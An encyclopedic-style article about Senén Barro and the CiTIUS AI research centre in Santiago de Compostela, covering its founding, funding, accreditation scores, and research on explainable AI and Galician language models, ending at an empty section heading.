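# Senén Barro, CiTIUS and the building of AI research in Galicia

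## The founding of CiTIUS and Barro's part in it

Senén Barro Ameneiro (As Pontes, 1962) is a Spanish professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of Santiago de Compostela (USC), a public university in Galicia, in north-west Spain. He earned his doctorate in physics there in 1988 and two years later founded the university's Intelligent Systems Group, which he led until 2019. He headed the department of electronics and computer science from 1993, became a full professor in 1995, and was rector, the head of the university, from 2002 to 2010. For the next seven years he was president of RedEmprendia, a network of Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American universities that promotes technology transfer and new companies. Since 2019 he has been scientific director of CiTIUS, USC's research centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligent technologies. Most of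 these dates come from CiTIUS's *Scientific Director Dr. Senén Barro Ameneiro* (2019), a curriculum vitae Barro signed that October.

CiTIUS had more than 160 researchers in 2024, according to its annual report, *Memoria de Actividades 2024*. Thirty were affiliated researchers, academics whom an outside committee had assessed before the centre admitted them. The rest were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and contract staff. The centre belongs to USC. The Xunta de Galicia, the regional government, accredits and partly funds it.

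Barro has held authority over CiTIUS twice, first as rector when the university created it in 2010 and again as its director since 2019. Another computer scientist, Paulo Félix Lamas, ran it for the nine years in between. That gap is the main reason it is hard to call Barro its founder.

### What makes a centre "singular"

CiTIUS is one of USC's singular research centres. "Singular" refers more to how the university organises the research than to its subject. Professors who join keep their posts in their departments and continue to teach there, moving only their research to the centre.

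CiTIUS's *Memoria de actividades 2017-2019* sets out four requirements that all these centres share, and the centre repeated them almost unchanged in 2024. An outside committee of scientists selects the researchers in open competition. The selected researchers join formally, and whether they stay depends on the committee's continuing evaluation of their work. The centre follows a strategic plan with measurable targets. A scientific director with executive powers coordinates the researchers to carry out that plan, and has much more authority over them than professors usually accept from a colleague.

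Under CiTIUS's original internal regulations, the *Regulamento de réxime interno* (2010), the external scientific committee reviews the centre's activity every year. Every four years it also carries out a general evaluation, which can consider whether the centre should continue to exist. The committee is advisory. The university appoints its members through a governing commission, chaired by the rector, which also takes the decisions. The commission needs a favourable report from the committee to admit new researchers, so the committee can in effect block an appointment.

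For the El Correo Gallego article *O modelo dos centros singulares afiánzase na USC e capta 13 millóns*, Casal (2015) spoke to José Luis Mascareñas, scientific director of CiQUS, the sister centre for chemistry. CiQUS had just gone through its first four-year evaluation. Mascareñas said that the lead researchers were under pressure to apply for money and win it, and that those who failed would probably not survive in the centre.

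### From the plan of 2001 to the building of 2012

USC planned such centres before Barro became rector. On 14 June 2001, when he was a head of department, its senate approved a strategic plan for 2002 to 2010 that provided for research centres in the university's priority areas, with a high output of good science and close ties to important Galician industries. The fullest official account of what followed is the *Resolución de 22 de septiembre de 2014* (2014), published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. It contains an amended funding agreement for the CiTIUS building, along with the project's description, budget and loan schedule. Its summary of the 2001 plan refers to sectoral centres in general, without naming information technology as one of the sectors.

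In 2009, USC's information technology researchers formed a "strategic grouping" under the CiTIUS name, one of eight that the Xunta recognised. CiTIUS's *What we are and what we do*, which includes its official history, treats this grouping as the centre's origin. Then, on 2 July 2009, the Spanish science ministry, the Xunta's department of economy and industry, and USC signed an agreement to build a Centre for Research in Information Technologies.

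The case for the building was partly practical and partly economic. The groups worked in the physics faculty, in premises the project description calls overcrowded, poorly equipped and lacking in safety. They were also scattered and had little to do with one another. In 2005 Galicia's income per head was 81% of the Spanish figure, and the region spent 0.86% of its output on research and development, against 1.07% in Spain and around 2% in the European Union. USC argued that a stronger information technology sector would help close the gap, and pointed to the work its groups had already done for companies such as Endesa, Siemens and Pescanova.

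AI was one part of this plan. The project had four research units:

- computer engineering, covering processors, embedded systems and parallel software
- artificial intelligence
- visual information, covering video processing and the synthesis of 3D images
- systems engineering, with applications in control, biomedicine, spatial information systems and remote sensing

A fifth unit, for managing innovation, was to deal with companies and the rest of the university. The AI unit's stated purpose was to develop systems that could reach their goals by using knowledge of a domain, gathering information and adapting to their surroundings. The gazette printed the description as the parties revised it in 2014, so some of it may postdate the original. But it still places the researchers in the physics faculty, which they had left two years earlier, and the parties declared that their revision did not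 change the general aims. The four units therefore probably date from 2009.

Meanwhile, USC was competing for a national label under the education ministry's Campus of International Excellence programme, which asked universities to propose a strategic project for a whole campus. USC's entry, Campus Vida, proposed to turn its southern campus in Santiago into a centre for the life sciences. *Campus Vida Candidatura Campus de Excelencia Internacional*, the university's project description for the bid, describes the network of singular centres as one of the main instruments. USC listed five of them, along with a support centre for animal experiments, and promised that outside scientific committees would select the researchers. The information technology centre fits a little awkwardly among centres for chemistry, molecular medicine and medical physics, but USC justified including it by saying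 that its work would include applying computing to the life sciences.

Barro's personal part is easiest to see here, because he presented the proposal himself. The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela reported at the time that he did so before an international committee of experts in Madrid, in the second phase of the competition. The ministry selected Campus Vida on 26 November 2009 and granted it 7.5 million euros. According to a headline on the university's news pages, Barro said the project marked a turning point for Galicia and its university.

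The Xunta de Galicia's *O Consello da Xunta autoriza a sinatura dun convenio de colaboración* explains that the 7.5 million was a loan from the ministry to the Xunta's education department, which agreed to repay it within fifteen years. The loan did not pay for the CiTIUS building, whose financing the parties had agreed almost five months before the award. The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's accounts for the year, *Memoria económica 2009*, list the 5 million euros from the science ministry to build CiTIUS separately from the 2.13 million from the Xunta under the excellence programme. Campus Vida gave the centre its organisational model and its place in a network.

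USC's governing council constituted CiTIUS as a singular centre on 27 May 2010 by approving its internal regulations. This came very late in Barro's rectorate. The Xunta's decree appointing his successor, Juan José Casares Long, is dated 17 June, three weeks later. As rector, Barro was by rule the first chair of the centre's governing commission, but he can only have held the post for those few weeks. The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's *Regulamento de réxime interno* (2010) for CiQUS, which the council had approved in February, opens with the same article as the CiTIUS regulations, with only the centre's name changed, which suggests a common template for the whole network.

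An annex to the CiTIUS regulations names the first 36 affiliated researchers, including Félix and Barro, who was still rector. The centre's history gives the initial number as 32, and Casal reported 32 selected researchers in 2015. Some of the 36 may never have taken up their places, or may have left early, but neither figure comes with an explanation. The group was stable, with 30 of the 36 still on the centre's list at the end of 2019.

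The researchers moved into their building on Campus Vida in September 2012. The project had an approved budget of 5 million euros. Under the 2009 agreement, the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF), which supports poorer regions of the European Union, was to cover up to 70% of it. Because ERDF money arrives late, the science ministry provided the entire sum up front, with 3.5 million as an advance on the European grant and 1.5 million as a ten-year, interest-free loan to USC.

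In October 2012 the European Commission raised the ERDF's share to 80% for regions in Galicia's category. On 5 June 2014 the ministry, the Xunta and USC changed their agreement to match. The European contribution rose to 4 million euros and the loan fell to 1 million, which saved the university half a million. USC had by then paid four annual instalments of 150,000 euros. It owed one more of that size and then 50,000 a year, with the last payment due on 31 October 2019. USC also had to make up the difference if the European money fell short of the advance.

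The amended agreement also shows that the outside committee influenced the building's design. On its advice, the designers provided about 730 square metres of large undivided spaces for doctoral students from different groups, instead of separate laboratories. The first researchers were to fill no more than two thirds of the capacity, which left room for later arrivals. The parties said these changes followed from their adopting the singular centre model after they had signed the agreement of July 2009. If that is right, the original project was for a building to house existing groups, and the more demanding institution developed over the following year.

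### Whether Barro founded it

Paulo Félix Lamas also has a direct claim to the title. "I have led the conception of CiTIUS," he writes in *Paulo Félix Lamas*, his profile on the centre's website, adding that he promoted its first strategic plan and helped to define it. He says he was head of the centre from 2010 to 2019 and deputy director from 2019 to 2020. His account of his own work would call for some caution if it stood alone, but the centre publishes it, and the centre's official history agrees on the main point, placing the creation of CiTIUS in 2010 under Félix's direction and not mentioning Barro until 2019.

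Félix's job title supports the same conclusion. He was *Director Comisario*, or commissioner director. The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's 2020 general rules, the *Regulamento para a Creación e Funcionamento de Centros Singulares de Investigación*, give that title to the researcher who leads the creation of a new centre and prepares its documents. This definition came ten years after CiTIUS was founded, so it cannot prove what the title meant in 2010, but USC wrote the rules to take in the experience of its existing centres, and Félix is an obvious precedent. Oddly, he kept a title suited to a start-up phase for nine years, although the 2010 regulations already provided for a scientific director on renewable four-year terms. Casal, too, called the heads of the two sister centres "scientific director" and Félix simply "director". Barro may well have been the first person to hold the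 full post of scientific director at CiTIUS.

The case for Barro's role rests on his eight years as rector, during which USC turned a general intention of 2001 into a network of centres with a common constitution, sites and money. The agreement of July 2009, the Campus Vida bid and the regulations of May 2010 all date from his term, and he defended the bid in person. Given his research background, he very probably took an interest in a computing centre. A university project of this size also does not go forward against the rector's wishes, and the rector's backing can matter more than the original idea.

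That makes him its institutional sponsor but doesn't show that he founded it. Barro seems to make the same distinction. His 2019 curriculum vitae lists him as founder of the Intelligent Systems Group and a founding member of Situm Technologies, a company that came out of CiTIUS in 2014, but under CiTIUS it lists only his directorship from 2019. His official biography, CiTIUS's *Senén Barro Ameneiro*, credits him as rector with promoting research, innovation and enterprise at USC, but describes Campus Vida as something "the institution developed" in the same period.

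The gazette names the institutions that signed in July 2009 but not the people. Barro, who represented the university as rector, presumably signed for USC. It is unclear who first proposed a centre for information technology, who wrote the project description, or whether the initiative came from the rectorate or from the researchers in the strategic grouping. It is also unclear who chose the members of the first outside committee, which assessed a list of researchers that included Barro, then the rector. Minutes of the governing council or the correspondence of 2008 and 2009 might settle these points. On the present evidence, Félix has the better claim to have conceived and built the centre, while Barro led the university that made it possible.

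After 2010, Barro remained an affiliated researcher at CiTIUS and head of his group. Casal mentions that the Galician weather service was then introducing a system for municipal forecasts by Barro and three colleagues. But Barro did not run the centre in those years, and its achievements up to 2019 came under Félix.

### The change of 2019

In April 2019 the governing commission approved changing the name from the Centre for Research in Information Technologies to the Centre for Research in Intelligent Technologies, and the Xunta authorised the change the same month. The acronym stayed the same because both names shorten to the same letters in Galician.

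On 28 May, the date given in CiTIUS's *Regulamento de réxime interno do “Centro Singular de Investigación en Tecnoloxías Intelixentes”* (2021), USC's governing council amended the regulations of 2010. The amendments put a scientific director and a deputy director in charge of the centre, abolished the post of technical manager, and gave the Xunta's secretary general for universities a seat on the governing commission. The regional government, which had already accredited and subsidised the centre, now had a vote on its plans and budget. Barro became scientific director and Félix his deputy. In April 2020 Paula López Martínez, an affiliated researcher since 2010, succeeded Félix, and CiTIUS's *Contact* page still lists her and Barro as the management.

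The third change, to the subject matter, had the longest-lasting effects. CiTIUS's report for 2017 to 2019 describes the move towards intelligent technologies as one of the first measures of the new scientific directorate, which would make it Barro's decision, or at least his and Félix's. The centre's history describes it more mildly, as recognising a direction that the research had already gradually taken. Both accounts are partly right. In 2018, with Félix still in charge, the centre had replaced its research programmes with eight new ones, half of them in machine learning, language technology, computer vision and personal robots. But the new name and declared specialisation went further than a change of programmes, which needn't make anyone leave, because researchers in other fields could conclude from them that the centre's future lay elsewhere. The exact date of Barro's appointment would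 help to show how far the new name was his doing, but the published accounts give only the year.

The Xunta de Galicia welcomed the change. In its notice of the public presentation, *O CiTIUS especializa a súa actividade investigadora no eido das tecnoloxías intelixentes*, it described CiTIUS as the only centre of its kind in Galicia and one of three in Spain. That position was an obvious advantage when public money for AI was growing and the Xunta was about to open a new round of accreditation, in which CiTIUS did well.

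CiTIUS later lost four affiliated researchers, José Manuel Cotos Yáñez, José Ángel Taboada González, José Ramón Ríos Viqueira and Julián Flores González, all members of the COGRADE research group. The governing commission accepted their request to leave on 9 January 2024. According to the CiTIUS report for that year, the main reason they gave was that their research fell outside intelligent technologies, which the centre had emphasised for years. The request was voluntary, and nothing in the report suggests that the outside committee had judged their work inadequate. The four have not published their own account, so we can only guess how much pressure they felt, if any.

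The departure of four of its thirty or so researchers was a real loss for a centre that admits them one at a time. Its open call in 2019 had produced only one new affiliation. The centre added enough researchers to end 2024 with thirty affiliated, one fewer than five years before. It had not become a centre for AI alone, since chip design and high-performance computing kept their programmes. But the 2009 project had covered information technology in general, with AI as one of four units, and the four researchers who left, all named in the annex of May 2010, had joined on those terms.

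## Budgets, accreditation and outside evaluation

CiTIUS gets most of its income from grants and contracts that its researchers win for particular projects. About 16% of its income in 2024 was structural funding, which goes to the centre itself and pays for the staff who manage the grants, look after the computers and handle the press. Most of the structural funding has come from the Xunta, which requires the centre to compete for accreditation every few years.

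### How the Xunta accredits a centre

The Xunta de Galicia's *Orde do 24 de outubro de 2023* (2023) opened the call for the current period and set its rules. The university, rather than the centre, applied. For each centre, it submitted an account of past results and a strategic research project running to 2027, which the scientific director also signed. A centre needed at least ten senior permanent researchers. Newcomers also had to meet thresholds for income, projects and publications, but a centre that had held the 2019 grant and passed its final review could use a simpler procedure.

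A panel of experts from outside the Galician universities then scores each application and interviews the centre's scientific director. The Xunta's secretariat for universities appoints this panel, which is separate from CiTIUS's own external scientific committee. The panel can award up to 200 points: 110 for the quality of the research, 60 for organisation and governance, and 30 for relevance to society. Scientific output such as publications is worth 25 points, compared with 30 for research projects, 20 for technology transfer and 15 for the centre's finances. A centre that is good at winning funding will therefore tend to score well, which brings it more funding.

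Five Xunta officials rank the applications using the panel's report, and the regional education department makes the award. A centre needs 120 points to receive an award. With 150 it earns accreditation and a place in the CIGUS network, the Xunta's group of accredited university centres. With 170 it gets an A, which the rules define as "very good".

The size of the grant depends on the centre's score. A centre with 150 points receives 400,000 euros for a full year, and one with 200 points receives a million. Between those scores, each extra point adds 12,000 euros a year. CiTIUS scored 172, which gives 664,000 euros. The letter grade does not affect the amount. With 169 points and a B, the centre would have received 36,000 euros a year less because of the three-point difference.

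The Xunta de Galicia's *Resolución do 19 de abril de 2024* (2024), which announced the results, also requires the university to keep the same scientific director for the whole award period. The university can replace the director only for good reason and with the Xunta's approval, after reports from the centre's own committee and the outside panel. A centre can lose its accreditation if it replaces its director without that approval, splits, or loses too many of its senior researchers. CiTIUS lists the current grant under Barro's name. This reflects his position as director more than his own research, but it makes him personally answerable for the plan.

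### The rounds of 2016, 2019 and 2024

CiTIUS first won this kind of grant in the 2016 call, when Paulo Félix ran the centre. In the next call, which opened in September 2019, it scored 165 out of 200 and received 2,207,777 euros. CiTIUS put the increase at 83%, the largest percentage rise among the seven centres that renewed their grants. The earlier grant must therefore have been about 1.2 million euros.

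Barro had become director only that year. The new project, "Intelligent technologies at every step", matched the centre's new focus and was presumably his in large part, but the record that the panel judged was mostly built under Félix, so both of them deserve credit for the result.

In the 2024 decision, four of the ten accredited centres got an A, and all four belong to USC. The table lists them alongside CITIC, the University of A Coruña's centre for information and communication technologies and the closest thing CiTIUS has to a rival in Galicia.

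| Centre | Field | Score | Grade | Grant 2024–2027 (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiQUS (USC) | Chemistry | 185 | A | 3,006,667 |
| IGFAE (USC) | High-energy physics | 183 | A | 2,918,667 |
| CiMUS (USC) | Molecular medicine | 180 | A | 2,786,667 |
| CiTIUS (USC) | Intelligent technologies | 172 | A | 2,434,667 |
| CITIC (A Coruña) | Information and communication technologies | 165 | B | 2,126,667 |

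CiTIUS has the lowest score of the four centres rated A, two points above the threshold. Its grant is 10% larger than the one it won in 2019, and the ERDF covers 1,328,000 euros of it. The centre received 442,667 euros for eight months of 2024, and the decision sets aside 664,000 euros for each year from 2025 to 2027.

According to CiTIUS's announcement of the result, the panel found "an outstanding performance" and praised the centre's organisation, its ability to attract projects, its ethical policies and its contribution to the university's degree in AI. The panel also approved of putting quality before quantity, which was the centre's own stated aim. The centre's plan for 2020 to 2023, as summarised in its *Memoria de actividades 2019-2021*, accepted that better publications might mean fewer of them. Some agreement is to be expected, because the panel works largely from the university's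 submission and the director's interview.

The centre chose these passages, and none of them is critical, although the panel withheld 28 points. The Xunta's decision gives scores and sums without reasons. Three of the missing points are probably those reserved for centres where women make up at least 40% of the senior permanent researchers, or where a woman is scientific director. CiTIUS had a male director, and at the end of 2021 only five of its 31 affiliated researchers were women. Only the full report could show where it lost the other 25 points. Outside experts, using the same scale for every centre, placed CiTIUS fourth out of ten.

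Barro called the grade extremely important because of its effect on the centre's funding. In a full year the grant equals about 9% of the centre's 2024 income, so the effect is moderate. The grant is probably most valuable because it lasts for several years and can pay for permanent needs, such as technical staff, that a single project would rarely cover.

### The accounts for 2024

CiTIUS divides its income for 2024 into three parts:

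- 1,157,257 euros of structural income, from the university and the Xunta's programme for research centres
- 5,401,216 euros of competitive income, which affiliated researchers won in public calls
- 759,637 euros of non-competitive income, from agreements, contracts and services

The total was about 7.3 million euros, of which 74% was competitive funding and 10% came from contracts and agreements. The label "competitive" is slightly misleading, since the centre also has to compete for the Xunta grant it counts as structural.

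The Xunta's 2024 payment under the new grant leaves about 715,000 euros of that year's structural income unexplained. USC's regular contribution is unlikely to cover that amount, because it never reached 45,000 euros a year between 2017 and 2021. The rest may be a late payment from an earlier award, in which case structural income was unusually high in 2024 and 16% is higher than usual.

Spending came to 4.9 million: 2.13 million on staff, 0.95 million on infrastructure and equipment, and 1.82 million on everything else. Income exceeded spending by 2.4 million, but this is not profit, because research grants often arrive before the work they fund and the centre has to spend them on that work in later years. The staff figure looks too small to include the salaries of the professors, who hold their posts in USC's departments. If it excludes them, the centre costs the public much more than its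 accounts show and depends more on the university than the 16% implies.

CiTIUS also reports that it "captured" 8.6 million euros in 2024. This is a different measure, which counts each award in full in the year the centre wins it, even if the money arrives over four years. The 8.6 million includes 2.6 million of basal funding, the centre's term for its structural money, for 2024 to 2027. It also includes 1.3 million for new international projects, 2.9 million for national ones, 0.9 million for work with industry, and 0.19 million in sponsorship for ECAI 2024, the European conference on AI that the centre organised.

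Counting this way makes the totals vary sharply from year to year. The centre captured 4.7 million euros in 2019, when it won its second Xunta grant, and 0.9 million in 2020, but its work did not shrink to the same degree. CiTIUS therefore also publishes a smoothed series, which spreads each award evenly over its life. For example, a grant of 200,000 euros running from July 2020 to June 2022 counts as 50,000 in 2020, 100,000 in 2021 and 50,000 in 2022.

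The centre also appears more dependent on basal funding when measured by the funds it captured than by its income. In 2024 basal funding was 30% of the funds captured, about twice its share of income. Income is the better guide for a single year, but the centre's success in winning grants is better judged over several years. From 2017 to 2021 CiTIUS captured 10.8 million, or 2.2 million a year, and basal funding made up 23% of that.

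Some of the figures do not quite agree. The centre's 2.6 million of basal funding is about 165,000 more than the Xunta awarded. The most likely explanation is that it includes money from USC, since the report for 2019 to 2021 listed USC and Xunta funding under the same heading. The 2.9 million for national projects is supposed to include two university-industry chairs, but the chairs alone are worth 3.1 million. These differences do not change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

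### The industry chairs and the business council

The two chairs are research and training programmes that a university runs with a company. CiTIUS won both in calls by Spain's ministry for the economy, so they are not simply corporate sponsorship. One, with the technology company Plexus, covers AI in personalised precision medicine and has 1.2 million euros. The other, supported by the telecommunications equipment maker Televés, covers microelectronic design and is worth 1.9 million euros.

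Both companies also have a seat on the centre's business council, which later became the Business and Social Council. CiTIUS set up the council in 2015, under Félix, to advise the director on strategy and collaboration with companies and to develop sponsorship and private funding. At the end of 2019 it had six members, including the chief executive of Plexus. By the end of 2021 the chief executive of Televés had joined, as had Víctor Álvarez Santos, founder and chief executive of Situm, the spin-off that Barro helped to found. By the end of 2024 the council had sixteen members, including people from Microsoft, Inditex, Indra and Accenture, from foundations, and from a body concerned with the ethics of AI.

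As scientific director, Barro appoints the council's members, who include a business associate of his and executives from two companies that are partners in the centre's largest recent national awards. Readers should know about these connections, but they are not evidence of anything improper. The council only advises, and the ministry awarded the chairs. Companies that work with a university are also an obvious source of advice on working with companies. Plexus and Indra sit on CITIC's business board too, according to CITIC's *Memoria de actividades 2025*.

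The pool of academic evaluators is just as small. Petia Radeva of the University of Barcelona joined CiTIUS's external scientific committee in 2024 and is also secretary of the equivalent board at CITIC. That board's president, Francisco Tirado, sat on the CiTIUS committee until 2024.

### Growth since 2019

CiTIUS grew from more than 100 researchers at the end of 2019 to more than 120 two years later and more than 160 in 2024. The number of affiliated researchers fell by one, so all the growth was among people who had not gone through the outside committee's selection. The number of doctoral theses in progress rose from 61 to 73, and the number of project staff without a doctorate rose from 6 in 2021 to 29 in 2024.

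Part of the increase probably comes from a change in how the centre counts researchers. In 2021 it created a "collaborating researcher" category for people who already worked with it regularly and used its facilities, but whom the committee had not assessed. There were 21 of them in 2024. Subtracting all 21 would overcorrect, because some had been counted in earlier totals as postdoctoral researchers, but the real growth was still somewhat smaller than the headline increase.

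CITIC is larger than CiTIUS, with 283 researchers in 2025, about 109 of them permanent. The Xunta's grant is the fairest basis for comparing their funding, because the same formula produced both figures. CiTIUS gets 664,000 euros for a full year and CITIC gets 580,000. The formula doesn't account for size, so CiTIUS receives roughly twice as much per researcher. In other respects the centres look more alike. CITIC had 27 international projects running in 2025, while CiTIUS had 12 in 2024 and won four more that year, or about one for every ten researchers at each centre. CITIC also brought in more than 1.5 million euros from new research contracts in 2025, compared with the 0.9 million that CiTIUS reported for new work with industry the year before. The comparisons of projects and contracts are rough, because the years differ and the definitions may too.

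CITIC also grew, from 17 active international projects in 2022 to 27 in 2025, although it did not change its name or specialisation as CiTIUS did. Governments were putting more money into AI and microchips in these years, including through the ministry's chairs, so any competent centre in the field would have had more funding to apply for in 2024 than in 2019, whoever was in charge.

Barro's share in the growth is hard to separate from that. He can fairly claim much of the credit for the change of focus, but the turn to European funding is less clearly his. The centre took part only occasionally in the European Union's main research programme before 2018, then won three projects in quick succession, starting around the time of the handover. One of them was a training network in explainable AI with Barro as principal investigator. Other awards belong to particular colleagues, such as David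 Glowacki, who arrived in 2021 with a whole team and a European Research Council grant for designing nanomaterials in virtual reality. In his foreword to the report for 2019 to 2021, Barro attributed the results to good work since the centre's beginnings and thanked Félix and Paula López by name.

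## Research on trustworthy AI and the Galician language

In 2024 CiTIUS organised its research into four areas and nine programmes, running from devices at one end to society at the other:

| Area | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Green and intelligent devices and computing | Electronic design of intelligent devices; high-performance computing |
| Foundations of AI | Machine learning and reasoning; data and process science |
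| Intelligent technologies | Virtual and augmented reality; language technologies; computer vision; robotics |
| Ethical, social, economic and cultural framework | Trustworthy AI |

Trustworthy AI means AI that meets technical, ethical and legal requirements such as reliability, transparency and fairness. CiTIUS devotes its fourth area to it and describes that area as including the other three. None of the eight programmes that CiTIUS adopted in 2018 had this name. CiTIUS began using the label under Barro, but some of the work it covers is older. Since at least 2012, he had taken part in research on the narrower question of how a computer can describe numbers in words.

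### Putting numbers into words

A program that summarises a patient's pulse readings for a nurse has to select what to report, check which sentences are true of the readings, and write one of them. The checking is hard because words like "high" and "most" have no sharp limits. Fuzzy logic handles this by letting a reading count as "high" to some degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy quantifiers treat "most" and "few" in the same way.

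An invented example shows the arithmetic. Say that membership in "high" is 0 at 80 beats a minute and rises evenly to 1 at 100. Of ten readings, five are at 100 or above and have membership 1. The others are 98, 92, 90, 86 and 84, with memberships of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ten values add up to 7.5, so the average is 0.75. Now let "most" be false for any proportion up to 0.3, fully true from 0.8, and rise in a straight line between them:

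truth = (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.9

"Most readings are high" is therefore true to degree 0.9. With a fixed limit, the program would count five high readings if the limit were 100 and eight if it were 90, so a small change in the limit could turn "half" into "most". The fuzzy result changes gradually. One weakness is that ten readings of 95 would also average 0.75 and give 0.9, although none of them is fully high. The result also depends heavily on how the curves for "high" and "most" are drawn.

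CiTIUS's list of Barro's projects includes one from 2012 to 2014 on the use of fuzzy quantifiers in statements about time, such as "most readings in the early morning are high". For such a statement, the program also has to decide how far each reading counts as early morning and weight it accordingly. Barro's later projects include a research network on generating language from data (2018 to 2020) and inVerbis, subtitled "Say it in words" (2019 to 2020), which had proof-of-concept funding from the Galician innovation agency.

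Explaining a decision takes an extra step, because the program must first identify what drove it. A common approach is to estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to the output. For example, a system that predicts heart disease might have relied mostly on blood pressure and age. The program can then insert the most important inputs into a sentence template, or pass the estimates to a large language model to write the explanation. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes both methods, and notes that templates are easy to control but tend to produce stiff text. A language model writes better, but it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

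Reiter (2019) pointed out in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* that a good explanation needs more than good prose. It should suit its purpose and its reader, have a narrative and causal structure, and make clear where uncertainty or poor data affect the result. Reiter's example is a human-written report for an oil company deciding whether to drill, which says that water or gas is "unlikely" to be "very close" to the well. Fuzzy logic is meant to give vague but useful words like these a precise meaning.

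### From NL4XAI to trustworthy language models

Barro's largest role in this field was as principal investigator of NL4XAI, a European training network on language technology for explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand why a system gave a particular output. CiTIUS coordinated the network, which ran from October 2019 to September 2024. Such networks mainly fund doctoral researchers at several institutions, so much of the credit for particular findings belongs to those researchers and their supervisors. Barro also co-authored a 2021 paper on the network's subject.

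Four later projects on his list continue the theme:

- XAI4SOC (2022 to 2025) applied explainable AI to healthy ageing and social wellbeing.
- TELSEC4TAI (2023 to 2025) dealt with the technical, ethical, legal, cultural and economic challenges of trustworthy AI.
- CONFIA (2025 to 2027) aims to develop trustworthy AI.
- HumanAIze (December 2025 to November 2028) aims to make large language models trustworthy and transparent.

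The research began with explaining one system's output, widened to the general conditions for trusting AI, and then moved to the language models that now dominate the field. The list is good evidence that Barro took part in these projects, but it doesn't give his role in any of them, so it is poor evidence of whose ideas they were. José María Alonso and Paulo Félix led XAI4SOC, and Manuel Lama and Juan Carlos Vidal led another listed project, on cardiac rehabilitation.

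Barro leads the precision medicine chair with Plexus. The chair brings together clinical, genetic and mathematical researchers from Santiago to use large sets of health data in diagnosis and treatment, and to train people to use AI responsibly.

One example of trustworthy AI in practice is a three-year, 227,875-euro project led by Barro's colleague Marta Núñez. It uses machine learning to find babies who are growing too slowly in the womb. Current methods detect only 15% to 50% of them. Doctors usually compare measurements from late scans with standard ranges, which takes little account of differences between pregnancies. Núñez's team plans to combine scans from several stages of pregnancy with information about the mother, measure and reduce bias in the model, and make its results explainable to doctors.

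Roberto Iglesias and Francisco Javier García Polo lead a 195,000-euro project on federated learning for robots. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. Trust is a problem because some devices may have unusual or noisy data, and a malicious participant could try to corrupt the model. Barro has co-authored a survey of federated learning. His listed projects include an earlier one, from 2018 to 2020, on continual machine learning across smart devices.

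### Why Galician needs its own models

Language models learn mostly from English text. In *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*, Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) note that English made up about 93% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 90% of that of Meta's Llama. Even German had only 0.17%, and Galician had almost none. Companies have little commercial reason to correct this for a small language whose speakers can also use Spanish. Researchers also have fewer tests in Galician, so errors are harder to notice.

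These figures come from old models, and commercial systems have improved greatly since. The technical papers on the Galician models compare them only with open models of modest size, so they don't measure how far the best commercial systems still fall short in Galician. Quality is also only one argument for a public model. In its announcement, *‘Carballo’, the first large-scale language model in history for Galician*, CiTIUS also argued that Galicia needed technology that was independent of large corporations and that local companies could use and adapt freely.

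That is the purpose of Proxecto Nós, an initiative of the Xunta that USC carries out through CiTIUS and the Galician Language Institute. Barro and eleven others wrote the 2022 paper that presented the project to other researchers. A project poster, *O galego na sociedade e economía da intelixencia artificial*, put the cost of the full plan at 15 million euros. Actual funding has been lower. For 2023 to 2025, CiTIUS reported 500,000 euros from the Xunta and 2 million from ILENIA, a 7.5-million-euro national project for Spain's languages. CiTIUS's own share of the combined 2.5 million was about 1.5 million.

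The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated ILENIA, which also had partners for Valencian and Basque. According to slides by Pichel (2023), a member of the Nós team, USC's tasks were to collect large amounts of good Galician text and recorded speech, build models for text, speech and translation, and develop practical uses for them. The project's website now offers a speech recogniser, a speech synthesiser, a translator and a chatbot.

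The text collection, CorpusNÓS, has 2.1 billion words in 9.7 million documents. Web crawling supplied 65% of the words, and agreements with newspapers, publishers and public bodies, including the Galician parliament and the Royal Galician Academy, supplied 19%. Books made up about 0.3%. CiTIUS's announcement of Carballo emphasised the organisations that had provided texts under these agreements, whose contribution was valuable, especially for quality.

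### The first Carballo models

Even 2.1 billion words are too few to train a good language model from scratch. In a 2024 paper that Barro did not co-author, Gamallo and colleagues therefore adapted existing models. They started with two that the Catalan project AINA had trained further in Catalan, Spanish and English. One was based on the multilingual model Bloom and the other on Cerebras-GPT, which was trained only on English. Both resulting Galician models have 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

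The team first replaced the tokeniser, which cuts text into the fragments a model processes. The new one had a vocabulary of 50,257 fragments chosen to suit Galician. Fragments that were also in the old vocabulary kept the numerical values the model had learned for them, and each new fragment started from the average of all the old values. The team then trained the models on CorpusNÓS at the Galician supercomputing centre to predict the next fragment. This method, called continual pretraining, needs less data because the model has already learned a good deal about related languages.

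For the main test, six linguists who did not know the details of the study read continuations of 60 Galician texts, some by the original writers and some by the models. They found errors of meaning in 9% of the human continuations and 28% of the generated ones, mostly abrupt changes of subject. Errors of form appeared in 41% of the texts from the Bloom-based model, 22% from the Cerebras-based one and 27% of the human texts. The human errors were mostly in punctuation and spacing, which suggests the corpus needed more cleaning, and the texts were too few to make much of the gap between 22% and 27%. More surprisingly, the Cerebras-based model, which had an English-only ancestor, made fewer errors of form than the Bloom-based one, which had a multilingual ancestor.

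The models did badly at answering questions. On a reading test with four possible answers, where guessing would score 25%, they scored 23% and 27%. On elementary science questions, they reached about 37%, against 34% for the best rival. Gamallo and colleagues say this clearly beats the other models, but the lead is barely larger than the margin of error. They are more convincing when they conclude that models of this size, without training in following instructions, are not ready for such tasks.

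Carballo was the first large language model for Galician, as CiTIUS called it, only in a limited sense. Bao, Pérez and Parapar had already trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama to respond in Galician, using 52,000 translated instructions and examples (*Conversations in Galician*, 2023). But Carballo was a more ambitious effort, which used a large body of Galician text to teach a model the language itself.

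### The 2025 models

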